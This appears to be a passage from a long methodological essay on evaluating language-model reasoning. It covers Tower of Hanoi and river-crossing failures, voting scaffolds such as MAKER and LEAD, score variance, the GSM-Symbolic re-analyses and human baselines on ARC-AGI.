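The manipulated histories are good evidence that past errors cause new ones. But past errors can't explain the first mistake in a list of moves, because everything before it was right. They also can't explain the 15-turn horizon, which ends at the first mistake too. In Apple's tests, earlier errors could have contributed only if the model made them in its thinking or took a detour through legal moves.

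Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. When Sinha and colleagues read the thinking, they found that the models didn't refer back to those answers, and the setup had also removed the thinking from earlier turns. The models may have avoided the bad history rather than recognized the errors in it. Hiding older turns from models without thinking also helped, which fits this explanation. Telling models to recheck their previous total worked less well, because it helped only some of them at first and the extra text filled their context sooner.

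Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's V3, answering without written steps, could add no more than six, while R1 could add more than 100. If the formula held, GPT-5's result would imply a step accuracy of about 99.99%, and its horizon at the more usual 50% success rate would be about three times as long.

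These counts can't be converted into a number of disks. A running total is one number, whereas Tower of Hanoi requires tracking the position of every disk. Numbers can also be added in any order or in groups, while each move in the puzzle depends on the one before. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in theory learn to add the whole list in parallel, so they repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, which are harder to multiply in parallel. Without written steps, no model could multiply even two matrices. Thinking helped considerably, as it had with addition.

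### A million moves without a mistake

The flawless run in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* was on a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The table above suggests that a puzzle of this size is out of reach, since even a 50% chance of finishing would need a step accuracy of about 99.99993%. The run used a system called MAKER with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model without a long chain of thought.

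MAKER is a scaffold, software around a model that splits up the task and handles the results. Each call gave the model the rules, the previous move, the current position and the rule for choosing the next move when the number of disks is even. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which the software put into the next call. The software discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the researchers had found such replies more likely to be wrong.

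The rest of the gain came from voting. For each step, the software collected replies until one answer had three more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins a vote with a required lead of *k* with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

Suppose the model gets 99.9% of steps right, which is roughly what the researchers measured for short replies. Without voting, its chance of completing a million steps is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. This works only if the errors are mostly independent, because voting can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

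One step took 18 votes. In two wrong replies that the researchers print, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2. The right answer eventually won, but the example shows that errors can depend on the position as well as on chance.

The model applied a short rule correctly in almost every position, including those with 20 disks. The researchers supplied the rule, although they note that models most often suggest the same one when asked for a strategy. The software tracked progress through the solution and removed nearly all the errors. No call had to plan or to remember more than one step, so the run doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could solve the puzzle with 20 disks, or even ten, in one reply. The researchers present the run as a test of execution and leave planning to future work.

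The researchers also found that the error rate per step stayed about the same as they added disks, which is further evidence that single moves don't get harder in larger puzzles.

### Steps that voting can't fix

Checker Jumping is harder to split up this way because of the few hard steps that Pushkin and Abbé found on large boards. When a model is wrong more than half the time at a step, voting makes an error more likely, because the wrong answer usually wins. Since each call receives only the current position, the next call continues from the faulty board.

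When o4-mini made a mistake on Checker Jumping, it had usually chosen the right move but written down the wrong board. It typically left out one red checker from a long row of them, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind these models, are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol. On Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's mistakes were mostly wrong moves.

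The failure on Checker Jumping may therefore come largely from the notation. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the squares but didn't test this. This would be a good control because it leaves the puzzle and the rule unchanged. Their finding may not explain Apple's Checker Jumping results, though, because Apple asked only for moves, so the models didn't have to write out any boards.

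Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, gives each call a little more context. The software first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers match. If they don't, it prompts for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts moves it has already accepted, then counts the remaining predictions for the disputed step as votes.

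Using LEAD, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with 13 checkers of each colour in 76% of 50 runs. It solved none when the software used only sequences starting from the current position. After the researchers changed how they drew the initial answers, GPT-5.2 solved the 323-move puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour in 80% of runs.

The earlier starting point helps because GPT-5.2 could do the hardest step but was unreliable when that step came first. With 15 checkers of each colour, it got the step right only half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Splitting the task into single moves had removed the errors that build up over a long reply, but it had introduced errors that occur when a reply starts at the hardest step.

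LEAD mostly prevents errors, though Pushkin and Abbé describe it as recovering from them. A model can revise its answer while it works through the eight moves, but once the software has accepted a wrong move, it discards every later sequence that conflicts with that move. In Tower of Hanoi, the supplied rule doesn't cover how to get back to the solution after a wrong move. In Checker Jumping, a lost checker turns the board into a different puzzle.

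LEAD also uses many tokens. With 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 used about 43.5 million per solution, or roughly 135,000 per move. Both OpenAI models ran at a low reasoning setting, so some of the hard steps might disappear at a higher one. The results are from March 2026, and newer models may have other hard steps or none at these sizes.

### Is unreliable execution a reasoning limit?

Sinha and colleagues argue that the failures in Apple's study don't show a reasoning limit. In their view, the models knew the correct plan, because they followed it for many moves before going wrong. A person who can do long division may still make a slip somewhere in a thousand problems, and that wouldn't show that they don't understand division. The error rate also changes with larger models, more thinking and voting, though none of these adds a new method. If accuracy per step is constant, the ability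 doesn't end at any particular problem size, and the horizon is only the point where the success rate drops below a percentage the tester chose.

This argument is convincing for Tower of Hanoi. A model that makes 100 correct moves has very probably learned the pattern, and small errors are enough to explain why it fails later. The argument is much weaker for River Crossing, where the models went wrong as early as the fourth move, because three correct crossings don't show that a model has a method for the remaining eight.

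Shojaee and colleagues take the opposite view and count following and checking logical steps as part of reasoning. A proof with one invalid line is not a proof, even if its author had the right idea. Sinha and colleagues' own definition of a reasoning task, as one that requires planning the steps and then executing them, partly supports this view. By that definition, a model that can't execute the steps can't do the task, even if it can plan them.

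Which answer is right depends on the claim. Models' failure to list the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle doesn't support the claim that they can't work out how to solve it, but it is direct evidence that a model can't be trusted to carry a long argument through on its own. MAKER's success doesn't count against this second claim, because in MAKER the software did the checking.

Planning and execution are also harder to separate than the experiments suggest. A model that doesn't know the solution has to search for one, and trying moves, checking them against the rules and remembering what it has ruled out are all execution. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected legal positions in River Crossing with two pairs, it misapplied a rule, which led it to a wrong plan. Supplying the algorithm can show that a model fails at execution even when it doesn't have to plan, but when a model can't find a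 plan by itself, poor execution may still be the reason.

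## Repeating the test with other prompts, seeds and items

The controls described so far change the task, the form of the answer or the help a model gets. To judge whether such a change matters, a tester needs to know how much the score varies when nothing important changes. A fall from 88% to 82% means little if the same model could score 82% on a second run of the original test.

### Four sources of variation

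A score can vary with the wording of the prompt, the random sampling of the reply, the choice of items and the version of the model. Repeating a test measures only the variation caused by what the tester changes between runs.

| Source | What the tester changes | What a repeated failure makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | The random seed | One unlucky reply |
| Wording | The phrasing of the same problem | A confusing prompt |
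| Items | The problem, at the same difficulty | One unusual problem |
| Model version | The model, with the same prompts and items | A weakness of one release |

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple took 25 samples per puzzle size, but only the model's random sampling varied between them. For each puzzle and size, the model got the same question in the same words every time. Tower of Hanoi has one standard instance for each number of disks. Blocks World allows many arrangements at each size, but they always used the same interleaving pattern. Their results therefore measure how reliably a model solves one instance of a puzzle at each size with one particular prompt. Even Tower of Hanoi can be varied somewhat, since they used only one of six possible pairs of starting and target pegs, all of which have equally long solutions.

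More draws can't replace more items. Suppose a tester takes *n* items, draws *k* replies to each and averages the results. The variance of that average is

(*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*

where *B* is the variance of the success rates between items and *W* is the average variance between replies to the same item. For example, take a model that solves half of the items 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so that *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.09. One reply to each of 100 items gives an average with a standard error (its typical random error) of 5 percentage points. Ten replies to each item reduce this only to 4.1 points. If the tester spends the same 1,000 replies on 1,000 different items, the error falls to 1.6 points.

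### What small samples allow

If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, it fails *n* independent tries in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tries, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 6% |
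| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These are one-sided 95% bounds. If the true success rate were higher than the bound, a run of failures that long would happen less than one time in twenty. When all *n* tries succeed, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/*n*).

The difference between a 0% and a 10% success rate matters for a claim that a model "cannot" solve a problem. A model that succeeds one time in ten can get through all the steps, but not reliably.

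Small samples can still support a comparison when the contrast is large. In the nine-disk test by Song and colleagues, R1 failed all five tries on its own and succeeded in all five when a computer ran its code. The true success rate could be as high as 45% in the first case and as low as 55% in the second. But if the form of the answer made no difference, a split this complete would occur less than 1% of the time.

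### Apple's temperature-zero test

Some critics blamed the collapse on random sampling, which can produce a wrong move at any point in a long list. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running R1 at a temperature of zero, so that it always picked the most likely token. R1 collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with sampling. They conclude that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse and even delays it slightly.

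At a temperature of zero, however, the same prompt produces the same reply, apart from small numerical differences between runs, so running it 25 times is much like running it once. Since each size has only one instance, accuracy at each size will be close to either 0% or 100%. A model that succeeds 18% of the time with sampling has an 82% chance of failing any single try, so one more failed reply is unsurprising, whatever causes the errors.

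R1 still failed at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token, so unlucky draws can't account for all its mistakes. But the test can't show what share of its mistakes at the normal temperature came from unlucky draws. Always picking the most likely token can also make a long reply repeat itself, which adds a new way to fail.

The Blocks World results show how little can be learned from a single reply. At temperature zero, R1 collapsed at four blocks, but with sampling it had a 44.1% success rate at that size and collapsed only at 30. These points are far apart, although Shojaee and colleagues write that the failures came at roughly the same points in all the puzzles. A better test would draw 100 replies at each of several temperatures. Getting a meaningful success rate at temperature zero would require varying the item or the wording, for instance by using all six pairs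 of pegs with several paraphrases.

The 18.2% success rate is uncertain because it comes from so few replies. With at most 25 replies, it must be either 4 out of 22, which would mean the format filter removed three replies, or 2 out of 11, which would mean it removed 14. The 95% interval for the true success rate is about 5% to 40% with 22 replies and about 2% to 52% with 11. Any step accuracy calculated from the 18.2% is therefore rough, and the claim that sampling moved the collapse from eight disks to nine is also uncertain.

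### How much wording and seeds matter

Prompt changes that a person would hardly notice can strongly affect a model's output. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, cite findings that a different separator or letter case can alter the output drastically. They trace the concern to 2024 work by Sclar and colleagues, which found that the effect didn't depend on a model's family or size. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, cite a study of business applications in which prompt format alone changed performance by up to 40%. Because that figure is a maximum, it can't be used to estimate the effect of an ordinary paraphrase.

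Şenol and colleagues designed a test that measures the effects of random sampling and wording separately. They gave seven models 975 questions from four benchmarks. To measure the effect of sampling, they collected three replies to each question at a temperature of 0.7. To measure the effect of wording, they used software to reword each question in three ways: replacing a word with a synonym, reordering clauses, and translating the question into French and back.

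Their robustness score has two weaknesses. First, it covers only the questions that the model got right in their original wording, and some of those answers were lucky. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting any question right, however it is worded. Its robustness score will be about 60%, even though the wording has no effect. Testers can account for this by comparing the score with how often the model repeats a correct answer to the unchanged question. Second, the software can't always produce a new version, for example when a question has no clauses to reorder. The formula as written counts each missing version as a failure, even though the model never received it.

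A robustness score also means little for a model that gets few of the original questions right. *MathRobust-LV* (2025), a benchmark of reworded mathematics problems, therefore counts a model as robust only if it also has high accuracy on the original questions.

The random draw alone can move a score by several points on a small benchmark. One year's AIME has 30 problems. If a model solves half of them 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, its score on a single run has a standard error of about 5.5 points from the draw alone. Two runs of the same model would then typically differ by 5 to 10 points, as much as many reported improvements. The remedy is to repeat the run, as in an example from *GSM-SEM* (2026), a benchmark of altered mathematics problems, where a model answers each version of a problem in five independent runs.

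### The same questions with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) varied the items in *GSM-Symbolic*, an earlier Apple paper that shares four authors with the puzzle study. They started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. They turned 100 of these into templates by marking the names and numbers as variables, and generated 50 versions of each, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models with eight worked examples in the prompt. For all except OpenAI's o1 models, which didn't allow it, they always took the most likely token, so the differences between sets came from the items and not from random sampling.

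They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and a version called NoOp, which adds a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
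| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied across the 50 sets, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They hypothesize that current models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

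### Were the drops larger than chance?

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts re-analysis by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, argues that chance would produce much of this. The variation between sets is easier to explain. If a model gets 82% of questions right, its score will vary by about 4 points from one set of 100 questions to another. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst scores should differ by about 17 points, slightly more than the 15-point gap for Phi-3.5-mini.

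The drops are less certain than they look because the original score rests on only 100 questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, 88 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 93%, and that range includes its 82.1% on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time. But their test treated the original score as exact and allowed for error only in the new ones.

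When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for error in both sets of scores, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference. Three did worse on the new versions, and one, Llama 3 8B, did better. Two of these four results are doubtful. The published scores of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on the new versions are identical to those of their instruction-tuned variants, including the margins of error, which may be a copying mistake.

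The results for the models as a group give some evidence of a real drop. Ivanova and colleagues picked seven roughly independent models and found a significant decline, though a second selection of seven gave weaker evidence. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but say that extensive statistical testing adds little to their main point. This is hard to accept for any claim about the drops themselves, because the evidence for such a claim is the size of the drops.

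Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the open models again and used a better test. Some templates are harder than others, and each original question has the same template as its 50 variants. Their statistical model takes this into account:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *u* + *bV*

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *a* is a constant, *u* is the easiness of the template, and *V* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. If *b* is clearly below zero, the model does worse on new versions of the same question. They found a significant change for eight of the 20 models before correcting for multiple tests. Chance alone should produce about one significant result in 20 tests.

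Długosz and colleagues present this as a challenge to the original paper, which it is, but eight of 20 is also many more than the three of 25 in the earlier re-analysis. One likely reason is that comparing versions of the same question makes a real drop easier to detect. And for the other 12 models, the result doesn't show that there was no drop, because 100 original questions are too few to reveal a small one. (Gemma 7B was not among the eight, although its published score had halved, which fits the suspicion of a copying mistake.)

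### Were the new questions harder?

Even a real drop doesn't show that models depend on memorised questions if the new versions are harder. Ivanova and colleagues point to a template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print as an example. In the original question, a child has 62 toys, including 31 building blocks, and the solver has to work out that 14 are bouncy balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it can't generate the original question. From separate addition tests, Ivanova and colleagues estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the model's 5.9-point drop, but it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

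Długosz and colleagues checked all the templates and found that the numbers in the new questions are systematically larger. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. The original toy question contains 62, 31, 8 and 9, which gives about 5.1, while a new version with 300, 60, 50 and 40 gives about 7.6. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight AI models. This doesn't prove that arithmetic caused those four drops. Because new versions tend to have larger numbers, the two effects are hard to separate, which makes their estimates less precise, and either effect can lose significance as a result.

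Długosz and colleagues also tried four other prompts on these eight models. Two had worked examples in ordinary language, and two asked for a Python function that a computer then ran. For five models, the drop was not significant with any of the new prompts. Phi-2's drop persisted with both ordinary-language prompts and disappeared with both code prompts, as expected if it had trouble with arithmetic. Llama 3 8B did poorly with the ordinary-language prompts and often gave no answer. But because the researchers retested only models that had already shown a significant change, some of the effects would probably have shrunk on any second test.

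The same dataset led to different conclusions depending on the prompt, which is a good reason not to judge a model by one prompt. All these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. In the original study, GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a point on the new versions.

### Irrelevant statements

The statistical objection doesn't apply to NoOp. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted these five from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy on NoOp was 32 points lower than on the versions without such irrelevant statements. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on NoOp than on the original questions.

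Another objection is that some of the added statements may be relevant. A reader who learns that five kiwis were small may wonder why the question mentions it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hasn't released the NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 945 questions, and accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each statement was irrelevant. On the 117 questions that passed, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

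GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the post used the version current when Apple's paper appeared. That version lost 32 points on Apple's questions and almost nothing on the audited ones, so the difference must come from the questions. The post concludes that Apple's observations were valid for 2024 models but no longer hold for the best current ones. However, its data suggest that even in 2024 the drop depended heavily on which statements the test used.

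A statement that misleads language models in general may also mislead the model doing the audit, which will then call it ambiguous and remove it. One rejected statement was that the same bags held 8 kg last season. A careful reader would ignore this, so removing it makes the test easier. Removing another statement, that three baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, was correct because it changes the answer. A second audit by Claude Opus kept 36% of the statements instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, so the strict filter is less likely to have produced the result. With 117 questions, though, the test could miss a drop of 3 or 4 points.

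An experiment in the original paper also suggests that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight worked examples, each with an irrelevant statement that the solution ignored. These should have made clear what to do, but Llama 3 8B did no better and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. Both models are small, so stronger ones might have followed the examples.

### Equal versions and harder versions

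Changing the names in a question should not change its difficulty. Changing the numbers keeps the difficulty the same only if the new numbers have about as many digits and require similar calculations. Adding a clause usually makes the question harder, and adding an irrelevant statement means the solver must also decide what matters. A drop in accuracy can suggest memorisation only if the difficulty stayed the same, because even a solver that reasons well but sometimes slips would do worse on harder questions.

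Mirzadeh and colleagues don't always keep these cases apart. They treat the faster decline in accuracy with two extra clauses as a sign of pattern matching, although each clause adds steps where a model can make a mistake. They also note that scores vary more between sets of harder questions, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that this follows from the lower accuracy. Chance moves a score on 100 questions by about 3 points when the true rate is 90% and by about 5 points when it is 60%. Not every model declined, as o1-preview scored 92.7% without extra clauses, 95.4% with one and 94.0% with two.

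A tester can keep the difficulty constant by requiring that each template can reproduce its original question, and by giving the new versions the same number of digits, operations and carries as the original. If the model still does worse on the new versions, memorisation becomes a much better explanation.

### Planning the repetitions

A tester can make most of these choices before running any model:

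1. Decide what the claim covers. If it is about Tower of Hanoi with eight disks in general, draw random starting and target positions instead of using the standard puzzle.
2. Write at least five paraphrases in advance and have someone check that they all pose the same problem. Keep them all, including those on which the model does badly.
3. Spend the budget on different items first, then on repeated draws. To claim that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time on one particular puzzle, plan for about 300 tries.
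4. Report an interval with every score. When several questions share a template, calculate the interval by resampling templates, because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions.
5. Record the exact model version and the temperature. When testing a new model on new items, run the old model on them as well, as *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* did with GPT-4o.
6. Publish the result for each prompt along with the average.

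Reporting only the best prompt inflates the score. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error of 5 points. The highest score will be nearly 8 points too high on average. A tester who picks the best prompt should measure it again on new items.

Refuting a claimed limit takes less evidence than establishing one. One prompt that works reliably on new items, without giving away the solution, shows that the model has the ability, even if nine other prompts fail. Failure with one prompt isn't enough to show that the model lacks the ability, but the case gets stronger with every reasonable wording on which the model fails.

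## Comparing with people on the same items

A model can fail an item with every prompt and seed because nobody could understand the item. Testers can check for this by showing the item to people in two roles. Reviewers, usually experts, read the item with its stated answer and judge whether the wording is clear and the answer correct. Test-takers work on the same items as the model without seeing the answers, and their measured performance under stated conditions is the human baseline. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reports on AI tests, covers the two jobs in separate entries, one on explaining why the stated answers are valid and one on calibrating baselines.

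### What people notice and a program doesn't

A solver program applies the rules as its programmer coded them, without using the prompt. Suppose a river-crossing prompt doesn't say whether a passenger who stays in the boat at the shore counts as being on that bank. The programmer picks one reading, perhaps without noticing the choice, and the solver's answers then match the grader's despite the ambiguity. A careful reviewer would see the gap, and human test-takers would reveal it by following different readings. In its transcript, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called Apple's River Crossing constraint unclear, and a few human readers could have shown whether the fault lay in the prompt or in the model.

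Reviewers can miss an ambiguity because knowing the answer makes the intended reading look obvious. Test-takers don't have that problem, but they can agree on a wrong answer. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses a question in which a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive answer for the coat is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. If most test-takers write $3, the item is still sound, but a reviewer has to confirm that.

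### The baseline Apple didn't report

A VentureBeat reporter asked the Apple researchers on X how they knew that people's accuracy wouldn't drop in the same way, since the study hadn't tested any people. Others added that people also falter on long puzzles, especially without pen and paper.

A reasoning limit is a property of the model, and a model that can't reason about eight disks has that limit even if every person shares it. Apple's accuracy figures are valid without a human baseline. But inferring a reasoning limit from those figures assumes that anyone who can't produce a faultless list can't do the reasoning. People provide a test of that assumption, because they can clearly reason about disks on pegs. A person with a 99.5% chance of getting each move right would still complete a 255-move list only 28% of the time. If people who can explain the method fail to write the list, the assumption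 is wrong, and a researcher needs other evidence to conclude that models have a reasoning limit. The claim that models don't "actually reason" also implicitly compares them with people, so it needs a human baseline more than Apple's own measurements do.

Even if people failed the same items, the models could still have a reasoning limit. People who had to give 255 moves from memory would struggle mostly with memory and patience. A model can look back at everything it has written in its reply, so it is more like a person with paper than one without. With eight disks, the models Apple tested had room to write down the position after every move. An informative baseline would test people with and without paper, and with and without a rule that gives the next move.

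### How people do on these puzzles

Psychologists often use Tower of Hanoi to measure planning, but usually with only a few disks. *Influence of allelic variations in relation to norepinephrine and mineralocorticoid receptors*, a pilot study of psychopathic traits, gave people five minutes to work through three, four and five disks. *Prospective memory and executive functions in adults across the wider autistic spectrum* used three disks and then four, and *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase* used four. These studies measured moves and time, and participants could see the disks throughout.

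In *Lost in Context* (2026), five models solved 93% to 100% of the puzzles with three to five disks, but 22% to 55% of those with eight. Human results on up to five disks therefore can't show whether people's accuracy would fall similarly at eight.

The data on river crossing are better. Knowles and Delaney (2005), in *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost*, gave students the version with three hobbits and three orcs, in which the orcs may never outnumber the hobbits on either bank. This is the reduced form of Apple's three-pair puzzle, and it also takes 11 crossings. Six of 70 students couldn't solve it within 20 minutes. In a second experiment, which required students to solve it twice, ten of 91 didn't finish in the time allowed.

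About one student in ten fails to solve the puzzle, even though its solution is short. The number of moves is evidently a poor guide to difficulty for people too. This makes the models' early failure on River Crossing less surprising than Shojaee and colleagues found it.

The students also had help that Apple's models lacked. They had to recite the rules before starting, practised on a smaller puzzle and could look the rules up at any time. When they tried an illegal move, the computer rejected it and let them continue. Students in the ordinary condition of the second experiment made an average of 6.48 illegal moves per attempt, and the reported spread implies that at least 40% of them made at least one. Apple's simulator would have failed those students at their first illegal move. How competent the students look therefore depends on whether the scoring lets them recover from a mistake.

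Another group had to rate ten words for pleasantness as a penalty each time they broke the rule about orcs. The penalty applied only on their first attempt, but they averaged 2.35 illegal moves over both attempts. The number of legal moves didn't change significantly. In a third experiment, the benefit carried over to a puzzle with the same structure and a different story. Knowles and Delaney conclude that the penalty mainly made people more cautious. Many of the illegal moves therefore came from people not checking the rule, rather than being unable to apply it.

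They distinguish three stages at which a person can avoid an illegal move: the move may never come to mind, the person may remember to check it, and the check may succeed. In Claude's transcript with two pairs, the check itself failed, since the model examined legal positions and rejected them. More caution might not have helped. A tester could find out how common each kind of failure is by telling models to check every move and counting the illegal moves that remain.

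The students made most of their illegal moves at two positions, which correspond to crossings 3 and 6 in the solution with three pairs. At crossing 3, the right move leaves all three orcs together on the far bank, which looks like a dead end. At crossing 6, a hobbit and an orc have to go back to the starting bank. The models Apple tested went wrong as early as crossing 4, but that isn't enough evidence to show that they had the same difficulty as people.

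None of this gives a baseline for Apple's puzzle. In *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, Jeffries, Polson and colleagues compared four versions of a river-crossing problem with the same structure but different cover stories. The story didn't affect how many legal moves people needed, but it greatly affected how many illegal moves they made. Apple's version also requires keeping track of named individuals, which raises the number of legal positions from 20 to 44. A proper baseline would require testing people with Apple's own prompt.

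### A benchmark built around human testing

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles like ConceptARC's, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to one or more test grids. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks and competitions. The foundation wanted tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so it tested candidate tasks on people before choosing which to keep.

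*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports testing 407 people, who worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions for $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. A task remained eligible only if at least two people solved all or part of it within their first two attempts. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), about nine or ten people attempted each task on average.

When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, its table of scores listed a "human panel" at 100% and, on the next line, the average of the panel at 60%. Other ways of counting give other numbers:

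| What the figure counts | Human score |
|---|---|
| Tasks that at least two people solved | 100% |
| Successful attempts, averaged by task | 75% |
| Successful attempts at individual test grids | 66% |
| The same, including tasks that were later dropped | 62% |
| Average of the panel in the launch table | 60% |

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post, argues that even 60% is too high for the semi-private set, the 120 tasks behind the published AI scores. An average of about 4.8 people solved each task, so if nine or ten tried each one, the average person solved 53% or fewer. That estimate may be too low, because Chollet and colleagues counted 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or about seven per grid. If the semi-private tasks also had seven attempts each, the figure would be about two-thirds.

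The panel's 100% can't tell us how well a typical person does, because a panel can solve tasks that most of its members can't. If each of *n* people has a probability *q* of solving a task, the probability that at least two of them solve it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* − *nq*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1)

With nine people, this gives:

| Share of people who could solve the task | Chance that at least two of nine do |
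|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 98% |

If a panel of nine people passes a task when at least two of them solve it, a task that only one person in five can solve is more likely than not to pass. Nine people who each solve half of the tasks would score 98% as a panel, and so would a model that solves half of the tasks if it got nine independent tries at each one and needed two successes. It is therefore fair to compare one run of a model with one person, and a set of runs with a panel scored under the same rule.

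The two-person result does support the claim that people can find the task's answer from the examples alone, since the grids are large enough that two people would hardly ever produce the intended one by luck. When a model fails such a task, then, the reason isn't that the task is impossible. To say that models do worse than ordinary people, though, a researcher needs the average human score, preferably from new test-takers, because choosing tasks that people happened to solve makes the original test-takers' average on those tasks slightly too high.

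A task can pass the two-person rule and still have a second answer that is just as good. ARC Prize allows two guesses per task because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous. The LessWrong post suggests that ambiguity might explain the low human average, and that even an ideal solver would get only half of such tasks right. But with two guesses, a solver who sees two equally good answers can submit both, so luck matters only when there are three or more.

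Later results make widespread ambiguity less likely. In May 2025, the best AI score that Chollet and colleagues listed was 3%, which they treat as noise. The LessWrong post reports 85% for Google's Gemini Deep Think, and according to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best models had passed 90% by July 2026. If the test were full of tasks with three or more equally good answers, a model would be unlikely to score that high by luck, unless the intended answers had leaked.

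The 2025 gap between people and models on ARC-AGI-2 was real, since people had solved the same tasks, but it closed in little more than a year. The best models now do better than the average person, although they still fall short of the panel's 100%. Human testing can show that the items are sound and that particular models do worse than people, but not why those models fail or whether the next ones will.

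The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, shows the difference between a panel and a person even more clearly. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes them as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people beat each game. In its published results for 25 of the games, people won 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and in 15 of those games fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. To score efficiency, ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best player on each level and later with the median player, which changed the meaning of "human level" for the same games.

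### Matching the conditions

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that people and models should get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. It recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Time, incentives and scoring matter as well. In practice, this means:

- Instructions: people read the prompt the model reads. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) did this with almost no added explanation, and had people type their answers instead of choosing from a list.
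- Examples: if the prompt contains a solved puzzle, as Apple's does, people see it too. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* also recruited a new person for every set of examples, since people learn from one set to the next and the models didn't.
- Time: minutes and tokens have no exchange rate, so the tester reports both limits and checks whether a longer one changes the result.
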